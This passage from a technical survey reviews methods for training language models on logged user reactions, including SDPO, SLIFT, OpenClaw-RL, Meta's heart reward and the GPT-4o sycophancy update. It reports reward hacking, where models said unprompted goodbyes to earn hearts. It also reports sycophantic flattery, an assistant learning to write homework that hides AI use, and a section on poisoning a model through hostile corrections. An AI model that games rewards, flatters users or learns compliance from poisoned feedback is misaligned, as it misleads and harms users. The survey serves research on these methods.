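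The A, B and C example shows what happens without that condition. Let the current policy be the reference and set $\beta=1$. If $V=0$, the loss is zero when A has a probability of 0.027, B has 0.015 and C has 0.958. If $V=2$, the loss is zero at 0.004, 0.002 and 0.994. The data fixes the ratio of A to B, which has improved from 1:4 to almost 2:1, but does not determine their combined probability. A network that predicts $V$ for many similar prompts may learn a sensible value, but the loss does not force it to. Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from a language model, so they did not test it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that motivated the method. DRO clearly beat KTO, an earlier method for single answers that treats $V$ as the same for every prompt in a batch.

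Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, remove the unknown by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, has the reference model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them all with a reward model, and replaces the score of the logged answer with its quantile, the share of reference answers that it equals or beats. Whatever the original scores looked like, quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average in $V$ then has an exact value:

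$$V=\beta\log\big[\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big].$$

Estimating $V$ directly is impractical by comparison. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about $10^{40}$ samples for normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$, because a few very rare, very good answers dominate the average.

With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that beats 90% of the reference answers should become 3.7 times as likely as before under the formula. A typical answer, which beats half of them, should become 15 times less likely, and one that beats 77% should stay about as likely as before. Since these targets are absolute, the model can't meet them by lowering the probability of both answers in a pair, as it can with DPO. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised a Llama 8B model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO raised it to 30.2%, while imitating correct programs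 lowered it to 18.8%.

QRPO can learn from a single logged answer, but it needs more than the user's reaction to that answer. It also needs the same user's reactions to the reference model's alternatives, which the logs don't contain. A reward model has to estimate them, so QRPO depends indirectly on any human annotation used to train the reward model or the model that labelled its data.

Ritter and colleagues estimate $V$ from a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt:

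$$\hat V=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta}.$$

In OAPL, a method from Ritter and colleagues, an older copy of the model generates the answers and also serves as the reference. The new model trains on these answers for a while, then replaces the copy, and training discards the old answers. The copy can fall more than 400 updates behind the new model, by their estimate about 100 times the lag in earlier approaches. GRPO, a relative of PPO, compares each answer with others to the same prompt. OAPL beat a version of GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition maths problems. On programming problems it matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, while generating about a third as many answers.

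The maths comparison used the best accuracy each run reached, so it would not reveal a later collapse. Better evidence of stability is that OAPL kept its answers varied and continued to improve as the number of attempts per problem rose to 256. Still, a lag of 400 updates is a small gap compared with training on logs from another company's model. With only one answer per prompt, $\hat V$ equals that answer's reward, so the method learns nothing.

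*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents A-LoL, an older and cruder solution to the same problem. A-LoL first trains a model to imitate the log, and a small added network learns to predict that model's reward on each prompt. It then drops every logged answer whose reward falls below the prediction and trains on the rest with clipped importance weights. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, this removed about a third of the answers, even though annotators had preferred all of them to an alternative. DPO got a slightly higher average reward, but its results varied more between runs and its answers were more than 50% longer than A-LoL's.

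Baheti and colleagues also trained on 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies and, separately, on 87,000 downvoted ones. The sum of five automatic scores, for qualities such as fluency and safety, rose from 2.93 to 3.28 with the upvoted replies and from 2.87 to 3.18 with the downvoted ones. After A-LoL's filtering, the downvoted replies were almost as useful for training as the upvoted ones. But A-LoL filtered the replies using the same automatic scores that measured the result, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn from the votes.

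These objectives ask for different things from a log:

| Method | Effect on bad answers | What it needs besides a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on positives | Ignores them | Nothing |
| A-LoL | Ignores answers that did worse than expected | A network that predicts the expected reward |
| TOPR | Lowers them with fading force | Logging probabilities |
| DPO | Lowers them relative to a better answer | Two answers to the same prompt |
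| DRO | Lowers them to a fixed target | A network that predicts $V$, and a log that covers the reference model's answers |
| QRPO | Lowers them to a fixed target | A reward model that can score new answers |
| OAPL | Lowers them to a fixed target | Several answers to the same prompt, and logging probabilities |

WildChat has one answer per prompt and no logging probabilities, so an outsider can't use it for TOPR, DPO or OAPL without adding to the data. Imitation is stable, but it suits some tasks better than others. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen 7B solved 9.2% of introductory programming problems after imitating correct programs and 7.7% after learning from both correct and incorrect ones. On competition problems, it solved 1.4% after imitation and 2.7% after learning from both. For the smaller Qwen 0.5B, penalizing incorrect programs in the ordinary way barely helped, while imitation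 worked, as did a variant that gave incorrect programs a small positive weight.

### Learning values from conversations

The objectives so far judge an answer as a whole. Value-based methods try to learn how much each token contributes. They estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after choosing token $a$ when the text so far is $s$, and update it towards

$$r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding the token. In principle this can combine a good opening from one conversation with a good ending from another, which no method that copies whole answers can do.

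Taking the maximum over estimated token values causes trouble on a fixed log. If 20,000 possible next tokens are all worth 0 and the estimates are typically off by about 0.1 in either direction, the largest estimate will be around 0.4, and it will probably belong to a token that the log never contains in that position. The update then passes this overestimate back to earlier tokens, one step at a time. In online training, the error would show up as soon as the model tried the token.

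ILQL (implicit language Q-learning, 2022) deals with this by keeping value estimates conservative and learning only from choices that the log supports. The estimates then steer a language model as it writes, making some tokens more likely and others less likely. Its developers trained it on dialogue and on subjective rewards, such as whether a comment counts as toxic. However, Anand and colleagues cite instability at the steering stage as a reason to prefer policy gradients, which train the model directly. *Q-SFT* describes a later method that avoids a separate value network. It trains the language model with a loss much like the supervised one, so that token probabilities serve as value estimates.

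The oldest work on values is also the closest to learning from user logs. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and colleagues (2019) collected conversations between people and more than 40 chatbots, and trained a new chatbot on the combined log. They computed the rewards afterwards from the conversations, without anyone labelling the answers, using signals such as the sentiment of the user's next message and how long the user kept talking. This let them try several rewards on the same log.

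When a chatbot was trained on logged conversations, ordinary value learning badly overestimated choices that weren't in the logs, and the researchers added two restraints. The first was a KL penalty at every token for departing from a language model already trained to imitate human conversation. This keeps the chatbot within the range of normal language, where the value estimates are more reliable. The second was a deliberately low estimate of each value, taken from several noisy copies of the network. In live conversations with people, the resulting chatbot showed clear improvements over earlier offline methods. In a follow-up with 80 new conversation partners, the KL-controlled chatbot again drew more positive responses and higher ratings than a leading alternative.

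These chatbots were far weaker than current models, and the gains were measured against methods that broke down on the same log. The KL penalty also addresses only the errors in the value estimates. It can keep a chatbot fluent while the chatbot learns to prolong conversations, even though users may keep talking because earlier answers were wrong.

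## Can a model learn from users' replies without any reward score?

The objectives in the previous section all start from a score for the answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead use chat models' existing ability to correct an answer after a user objects to it. When a user writes "I said YES or NO only", most models get the answer right on the second attempt. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) trains the model to give that corrected answer on the first attempt.

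In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger teacher. In SDPO, the student and the teacher are the same model, except that the teacher also sees the user's next message in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the method and applied it to feedback from a task's environment.

### Scoring the same answer twice

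For each record $(x,y,o)$, SDPO first computes the probability that the model gives to every token of the answer $y$ after the conversation $x$. It then adds the user's message $o$ to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model with this longer prompt is the hindsight policy. It doesn't write a new answer. The advantage of token $y_i$ is the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

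$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability without the user's message and $q_i$ is its probability with the message in the prompt. Here is the calculation for "YES, water is wet." and the complaint "I said YES or NO only.", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
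| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

The comma gets most of the blame because the answer should have stopped there. "YES" becomes slightly more likely, whereas a reward of −1 for the whole answer would have made it less likely. The last two words get almost no blame because "is wet" naturally follows "YES, water" whether or not the user complains.

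The corresponding loss compares the two distributions over all possible next tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$, and the bar means that each update treats the hindsight policy as a constant. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that the teacher could otherwise move towards the student and learn to ignore the extra information. Suppose that after "YES" the model can only write a comma or stop. The KL divergence is about 0.83, and it falls to zero once the probability of the comma drops to 0.05. If the probability drops below 0.05, the advantage turns positive and pushes it back up.

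SDPO gives every token a definite target, as DRO and QRPO do for whole answers, and its loss can't fall below zero. In principle, this keeps training from lowering the probability of penalized answers without limit, which is how REINFORCE fails on old data. But the target comes from the model's own weights, so it can drift from one update to the next.

### Does the advantage measure satisfaction?

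Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that SDPO implicitly maximises a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, the user's true opinion of the answer. The argument has two assumptions, which they call idealised. The first is that users choose their next message according to its reward:

$$p(o\mid x,y)=\frac{p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}.$$

Here $p(o\mid x)$ is the probability of the message before taking the answer into account, $r(x,y)$ is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the user's possible messages, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second assumption is that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule, which means it multiplies each answer's original probability by the probability that the user would reply to that answer with $o$, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

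Together the two assumptions imply that the advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send, is $r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$.

$Z$ depends on the answer, so it can change how the answers are ranked. In the derivations behind DRO and QRPO, the matching term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and can't affect their order. Suppose the policy gives the bare "YES" and the full sentence with probability one half each, and that users always say thanks for the first and always complain about the second. By Bayes' rule, a complaint then means that the user must have seen the sentence, so the sentence's probability rises from 0.5 to 1, an advantage of +0.69. The bare "YES" also gets +0.69 when a user says thanks. Under these assumptions, SDPO would reinforce both answers equally.

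More generally, $r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$ equals the KL divergence between the messages that follow this answer and those expected beforehand. It measures how distinctive the reaction is, whether or not it is favourable. SDPO can still work because a real chat model, prompted to use the message as guidance, follows the complaint like an instruction rather than treating it as a clue about what came before. The case for the method therefore depends more on experiments than on this proposition.

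Real users don't fit the first assumption well either. Most follow-ups in WildChat are new requests that have nothing to do with the answer, and some users praise a model for breaking its rules. The unrelated requests seem to do little harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues computed the advantages for 24 example exchanges with Qwen3-8B. When the user asked the model to rewrite an email in a formal tone, words in the email such as "Hey" and "Quick" had large negative advantages. When the user instead asked for 27 times 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. Some unrelated messages produced weakly positive advantages. These examples illustrate the method's behavior but don't measure its error rate.

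### Training on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

SDPO was designed for a model that learns from its own conversations. Without GPT's token probabilities, Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't apply importance weights to the WildChat answers. They replaced the average over the model's own answers with an average over the log $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

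They describe this surrogate objective as biased. Both distributions inside the KL divergence correctly belong to the model in training, but the bias arises because they are compared on GPT's partial answers $y_{<i}$, using messages $o$ that react to GPT's answers. If Qwen3 would nearly always stop after "YES", most of the update from the record about water still concerns what to write after "YES, water", a position that Qwen3 seldom reaches. The log also contains no complaints about any mistakes that Qwen3 makes but GPT-3.5 didn't.

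Li and colleagues put a limit on part of this bias. If no single partial answer can produce a gradient larger than $G$, then

$$\|g_{\text{log}}-g_{\text{on}}\|\le 2G\,D_{\text{TV}},$$

where $g_{\text{log}}$ and $g_{\text{on}}$ are the gradients with logged and with fresh answers. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two sets of partial answers, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The bound is useful for a log from last week's version of a model. For long answers from another company's model, the distance is probably close to 1, and the bound then says only that two vectors no longer than $G$ differ by at most $2G$, which is always true. The calculation also keeps the logged feedback fixed, although users would have reacted differently to different answers.

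The teacher may also be less reliable partway through an answer it did not generate. In a simple navigation task, *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that a teacher's guidance was good near the paths it would take itself and noisier farther from them.

A second mismatch can arise when SDPO saves computation by updating on one token at each position instead of comparing the whole vocabulary. This gives the right gradient on average if the model being trained samples that token, so it would have to sample a new one at each logged position. Using GPT-4's token instead biases the update, even relative to the surrogate. The target stays the same, though, because the advantage is zero wherever the two policies agree.

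Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to estimate the missing probabilities by training a model to imitate the logged answers, but in preliminary experiments this made no meaningful difference to performance.

### Results on real conversations

In the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the 50,000 or so records from the filtered conversations, with two passes and the same settings for each. They tested general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0), instructions whose fulfilment a program can check (IFEval), hard prompts in maths and coding, creative writing (both from ArenaHard-v2) and knowledge (MMLU-Pro). Each cell gives the score before and after training:

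| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random sample of WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
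| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

No model collapsed, even when trained on unfiltered conversations without a reward or a separate KL penalty, which is good evidence that optimisation is stable over two passes. The improvements are mostly small. The exception is an 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval, but the same model lost 1.2 points on hard prompts. The researchers had also compared four learning rates on that model before fixing one for all the models.

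It's unclear how much of the rest is noise, because each model has a single score without a margin of error. Qwen3-8B's 1.1-point gain on IFEval corresponds to about six of the benchmark's 541 prompts. When Li and colleagues trained models of similar size five times each, IFEval scores typically varied by 0.7 to 1 point between runs.

A control experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues is convincing evidence that SDPO's gains did not come from copying the logged answers. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the same GPT answers, and its scores fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval, from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval and from 58.1 to 51.2 on MMLU-Pro. Many of those answers came from an older, weaker model, and users were dissatisfied in more than half of the conversations. Imitation is the safest objective for optimisation stability, but here it seriously damaged behavioural stability.

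Another missing control would replace each user's message with one from an unrelated conversation and measure how much of the gain remained. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to run it. In the paper's maths experiments, the teacher received a larger model's solution, and whether that solution reached the correct answer made little difference. An improvement after self-distillation is therefore weak evidence that the extra information was correct. The larger gains from filtered conversations suggest that the content of users' messages matters, but the two sets of conversations also differ in other ways.

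### Learning one simulated user's taste

SDPO's most striking results come from simulated users and newly generated answers, so they provide little evidence about learning from logs. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and judged the summaries. It preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its style.

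In another experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated users with three compatible preferences, one after another, for 500 interactions each. Qwen3-8B learned the later preferences without losing the earlier ones.

The simulator was instructed to comment only on the preference in question, and the judge was instructed to ignore factual accuracy. The experiments therefore show that SDPO can learn a clear stylistic preference very quickly, but they can't show whether the summaries stayed correct.

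### Later tests with worse results

Li and colleagues, who compared simulated and real feedback, also ran SDPO as a baseline for their own method, SLIFT. Their results contradict the earlier ones. In the rows below, the MemoryBench results used simulated feedback for training, and the others used 15,000 real WildFB records. "Generalist only" is a simpler version of SLIFT.

| Test and model | Untrained | SDPO | SLIFT, Generalist only | SLIFT |
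|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBench, Qwen3-8B | 49.17 | 49.56 | 51.88 | 55.85 |
| MemoryBench, Ministral3-14B | 49.81 | 48.69 | 51.42 | 53.22 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen3-8B | 44.51 | 41.76 | 47.02 | 47.68 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Ministral3-14B | 63.83 | 60.76 | 64.27 | 66.35 |
| IFEval, Qwen3-8B | 82.55 | 79.82 | 84.40 | 86.44 |
| IFEval, Ministral3-14B | 65.92 | 63.51 | 67.28 | 69.71 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 62.32 | 60.47 | 62.15 | 62.15 |
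| MMLU-Pro, Ministral3-14B | 52.31 | 50.47 | 52.20 | 52.20 |

With simulated feedback, SDPO barely helped Qwen3-8B and made Ministral3-14B worse. With real feedback, it lowered every score for both models. Yet Kleine Buening and colleagues had improved Qwen3-8B with conversations from the same source.

Noisy feedback is an unlikely explanation. WildFB leaves out neutral messages, so it should be cleaner than the random sample of WildChat on which SDPO still gained 1.4 points. Unlike the earlier team, Li and colleagues trained a small added set of weights (a LoRA adapter), compared whole next-token distributions and averaged the loss over each answer's length. Their evaluation also differed. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 44.5 on AlpacaEval in their tests and 49.3 in the earlier ones, a gap larger than SDPO's reported gain. Researchers also tend to put less effort into tuning a rival's method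 than their own. Until a third team repeats the experiment, it is safest to conclude that logged SDPO can help or hurt depending on details nobody has identified.

Training on fresh answers can still make a model worse. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with on-policy SDPO on customer-service tasks, using what the environment returned after each action as feedback. The success rate rose from 27.2% to 30.4%, but scores on general tests fell, from 34.4 to 31.0 on MMLU-Pro and from 82.6 to 81.2 on IFEval. Giving the teacher more information, including the true outcome of each task, reduced the success rate to 22.5%.

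### Sorting feedback before learning from it

One reason hindsight can mislead is that the teacher has information the student lacks. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the hindsight policy lowers the probability of cheese. The student learns to leave out cheese for everyone, because its prompt doesn't show that this user wants a vegan recipe. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general condition: extra context helps only if the student can turn it into behaviour that works without that context.

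SLIFT tries to meet this condition by splitting each message into separate points and sorting them. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, as with a factual correction or a length limit the user had set. It is a "Spec" if compatible with the request but optional, as with a wish for a cooking analogy. Anything else, including an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null". The untrained model sorts the points itself using a written rubric. In the WildFB records, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By this count, most of SDPO's updates come from points that shouldn't change the model's default behaviour.

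Only the Fixes train the main adapter, the Generalist. Its loss at each position is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{hindsight}})+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}),$$

where $p$ is the Generalist's next-token distribution. The second term anchors it to the original model without any feedback. Both targets come from a frozen copy, so unlike SDPO's they can't drift during training. The best compromise is proportional to $p_{\text{hindsight}}^{2/3}\,p_{\text{original}}^{1/3}$. For the comma after "YES", with a hindsight probability of 0.05 and an original one of 0.5, that gives about 0.12. The anchor thus leaves some of the error in place in exchange for less disturbance elsewhere.

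Specs go to a second adapter, the Specialist, which reads the request and the Generalist's draft. It outputs KEEP if the draft needs no change, or APPLY with brief guidance for one revision. The Specialist changed fewer than a fifth of the answers on each test, and none on MMLU-Pro.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. Training the Specialist without KEEP examples lowered scores the most, cutting Ministral3-14B's IFEval score from 69.7 to 57.6. A model that never learns when to leave an answer alone apparently breaks instructions it had already followed. Sorting the points without seeing the original request lowered the MemoryBench score from 53.2 to 50.7. Teaching Specs to the Generalist worked about as well as discarding them (51.1 against 51.4). Qwen3-8B showed the same general pattern.

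None of these ablations removes the anchor or the frozen teacher. The Generalist clearly beats SDPO, but the difference could come from the sorting, the anchor, the frozen teacher or all of them. The full system can revise its answers at test time, so the Generalist is the fairer comparison with SDPO. On AlpacaEval, the Generalist scores 2.5 points higher than the untrained model for Qwen3-8B and 0.4 points higher for Ministral3-14B.

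### When the teacher and the student disagree too much

A user's message can change the teacher's predictions so much that the student receives huge updates on a few tokens. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored fixed answers with and without a hint in the prompt and found that some log-probability differences were extreme. The paper's system, which trains personal assistants while people use them, has two safeguards.

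In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model decides whether the user's reply contains a useful correction and, if so, writes three short hints based on it. For each hint, the method compares the teacher's four most likely tokens at every position with the student's four, then keeps the hint with the greatest overlap for the teacher to use. A precise hint such as "answer with one word" should leave the teacher's predictions unchanged at most positions, while a vague one may change them everywhere. But this rule also favours hints that require only small changes, so it may pass over a correct hint that requires a completely different answer.

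The second safeguard clips the log-probability difference to between −1 and 1 in the experiments with personal assistants, so the comma's −2.30 would become −1. Clipping slows the correction but doesn't change where it ends, because the difference keeps its sign until the student and the teacher agree. In a separate test on maths with tools, half of the responses hit the length limit by the end of training without clipping, compared with a fifth with clipping.

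OpenClaw-RL doesn't learn from replies alone. The judge model also rates each answer as good, bad or neutral after reading the user's reaction, and training combines this reward with the hints. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the assistant needed before it met a simulated user's preferences three times in a row:

| Method | Average sessions, three users sharing a model | Average sessions, one model per user |
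|---|---|---|
| Hints and rewards | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes, no training (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was the slowest method. Wang and colleagues point out that only some replies contain a correction, while nearly every reply supports at least a rough verdict. In a test with the larger Qwen3-32B, choosing hints at random removed their benefit. The combined method then took 16.1 sessions, compared with 15.8 for rewards alone.

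How the update was computed mattered even more. When the combined method used only the token the model had written at each position, instead of its four likeliest tokens, the average rose from 10.3 to 31.0 sessions. Kleine Buening and colleagues use one token per position in their experiments, so using more might make their method learn faster.

All these users were simulated, and their preferences were easy to detect, such as no bold text or at least 100 tokens of comments. The assistant also learned from its own recent answers, so the safeguards deal with a mismatch between teacher and student, not between an old model and a new one. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes another remedy for this mismatch, running the teacher with and without the feedback and transferring only the resulting change to the student. Where the feedback makes no difference, the target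 is the student's own prediction.

### What takes the place of annotation

SDPO depends on how well earlier training, much of it based on human labels, taught the model to act on complaints. The two Olmo3 models allow a rough check because they are the same model before and after preference training. SDPO improved the earlier one by 0.9 points on AlpacaEval and not at all on creative writing, while the later one improved by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.8 on creative writing. The original work on self-distillation also reports that the method benefits from stronger models. But size alone isn't enough. In OpenClaw-RL, Qwen3-32B took slightly longer than a 4-billion-parameter model to learn users' preferences.

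Guo and colleagues strengthened the teacher without labels by training the model to predict the feedback that would follow each action, alongside self-distillation. This raised the teacher's success rate on the customer-service tasks from 30.1% to 46.7% and the student's from 29.4% to 38.7%, and scores on general tests no longer fell. Chat logs contain equivalent feedback, because they record what each user wrote next. But Guo and colleagues tested only agent tasks, and a tool's output is easier to predict than a user's reply.

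SLIFT and OpenClaw-RL both give a model written instructions to do some of the work that annotators would otherwise do. The only check on how SLIFT sorts feedback came from another model, Qwen3.7-Max, which agreed with about 84% of the labels on real feedback. A sorting error can make one user's taste the default for everyone.

The evaluation also relies partly on other models. GPT-4 Turbo scored AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 scored ArenaHard, and both may share the blind spot for feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in such judges. IFEval and MMLU-Pro avoid this problem because programs can check the answers, and SDPO gained at most 1.3 points on those two tests.

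### Hostile replies

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't by itself distinguish benign users from adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns directly from them. The training rule treats a complaint about a wrong answer the same way as a complaint about a justified refusal.

The model's existing safety training gives some protection. If the model would still refuse after reading the user's complaint, the refusal keeps roughly the same probability and the update is small. The greater danger is a message that persuades the model to comply. Without training, that message would affect only one conversation, but SDPO trains the model to comply from the start, so later users don't need the argument. In the simulations, 50 interactions were enough to change a model's style, although an attacker's messages would have less effect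 in a log shared with many other users.

Users' preferences can be a problem even when they aren't hostile. In OpenClaw-RL, one simulated user was a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and the assistant learned to provide it after about 12 sessions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, adding principles to the hindsight prompt so that the model would interpret a user's message according to those principles. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B scored practically the same before training (36.6%) and after (36.5%) on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But none of their benchmarks measured how the trained models respond to harmful requests.

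## What happens when a deployed product is trained on its users' reactions?

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have all trained products on their users' reactions and published accounts of the results. The reactions improved in each case. It is harder to establish whether the answers also got better, because a heart reaction or an accepted suggestion reflects only what the user could notice at the time.

### Hearts at Meta

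Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared three buttons in Meta's chatbot by checking whether people who used them on their first day were still active in the second week. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. These are only correlations. People who already like a chatbot may be more inclined both to send hearts and to come back.

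Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a random sample of the logs would contain very few positive examples. Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a small Llama model to predict whether an answer would get one. Given one answer that got a heart and one that didn't, this classifier scores the first higher about 85% of the time. It treats the absence of a heart as a negative label, so it also learns which topics tend to draw hearts (their reaction propensity). Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

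The classifier predicted live results well. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But prediction was easier here because Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn a high score from the classifier.

The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, giving the classifier's score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three learned from the helpfulness and safety reward models, which Meta had built from annotators' judgements. The current model wrote four new answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. Each version then answered about a million prompts from real users.

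| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (live) | about 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts (live) | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in the classifier's score | | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is convincing, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. For the smaller weight, the interval runs from under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Meta assigned users to versions but calculated the intervals as if every prompt came from a different person.

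Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave all comparisons between answers unchanged but shrink the 16% to about 2%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts gaps between scores into preference rates, which are more meaningful. If the scores are on its usual scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. This is a real loss in helpfulness, though smaller than 16% suggests. It is also a reward model's estimate, since the live test didn't ask users whether the answers had helped them.

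The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues had found that the classifier was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and expected it to be useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this problem, so they relied on the safety reward model to counteract it.

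### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The models trained on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greeted the version with the smaller weight, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the larger weight said goodbye turn after turn.

The training data encouraged this behaviour. People often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In most of those cases, the user was probably satisfied and about to leave before the chatbot wrote its farewell. But the log records only that farewells and hearts occurred together, and a policy trained on this correlation can say goodbye even when the user isn't about to leave.

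The classifier could see up to ten turns of the conversation, so in principle it could have learned that a farewell only makes sense at the end. However, the old chatbot presumably said goodbye mid-conversation very rarely, so the log contained few unwelcome farewells. Even those few would hardly have stood out for lacking a heart, since 99.9% of all messages get none.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only for the larger weight, but the smaller one already produced over 60% of the increase in "bye". Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, so the two seem to differ only in degree.

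The increases in the classifier's score, 18% and 33%, fall within the margins of error for the live increases in hearts. The classifier therefore remained a reasonable guide to hearts even after training had optimised for its score, and these results do not suggest that the policy simply exploited the classifier's errors. The larger problem is that hearts are an incomplete measure of a good answer.

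Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. Under a weighted sum, a large gain in predicted hearts can compensate for a less helpful answer. Requiring a minimum level of helpfulness would prevent that. Another option is to retrain the classifier on reactions to the new model, since that data would include many more misplaced goodbyes.

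### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation. The update added new ways of using memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It says that thumbs ratings in particular can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

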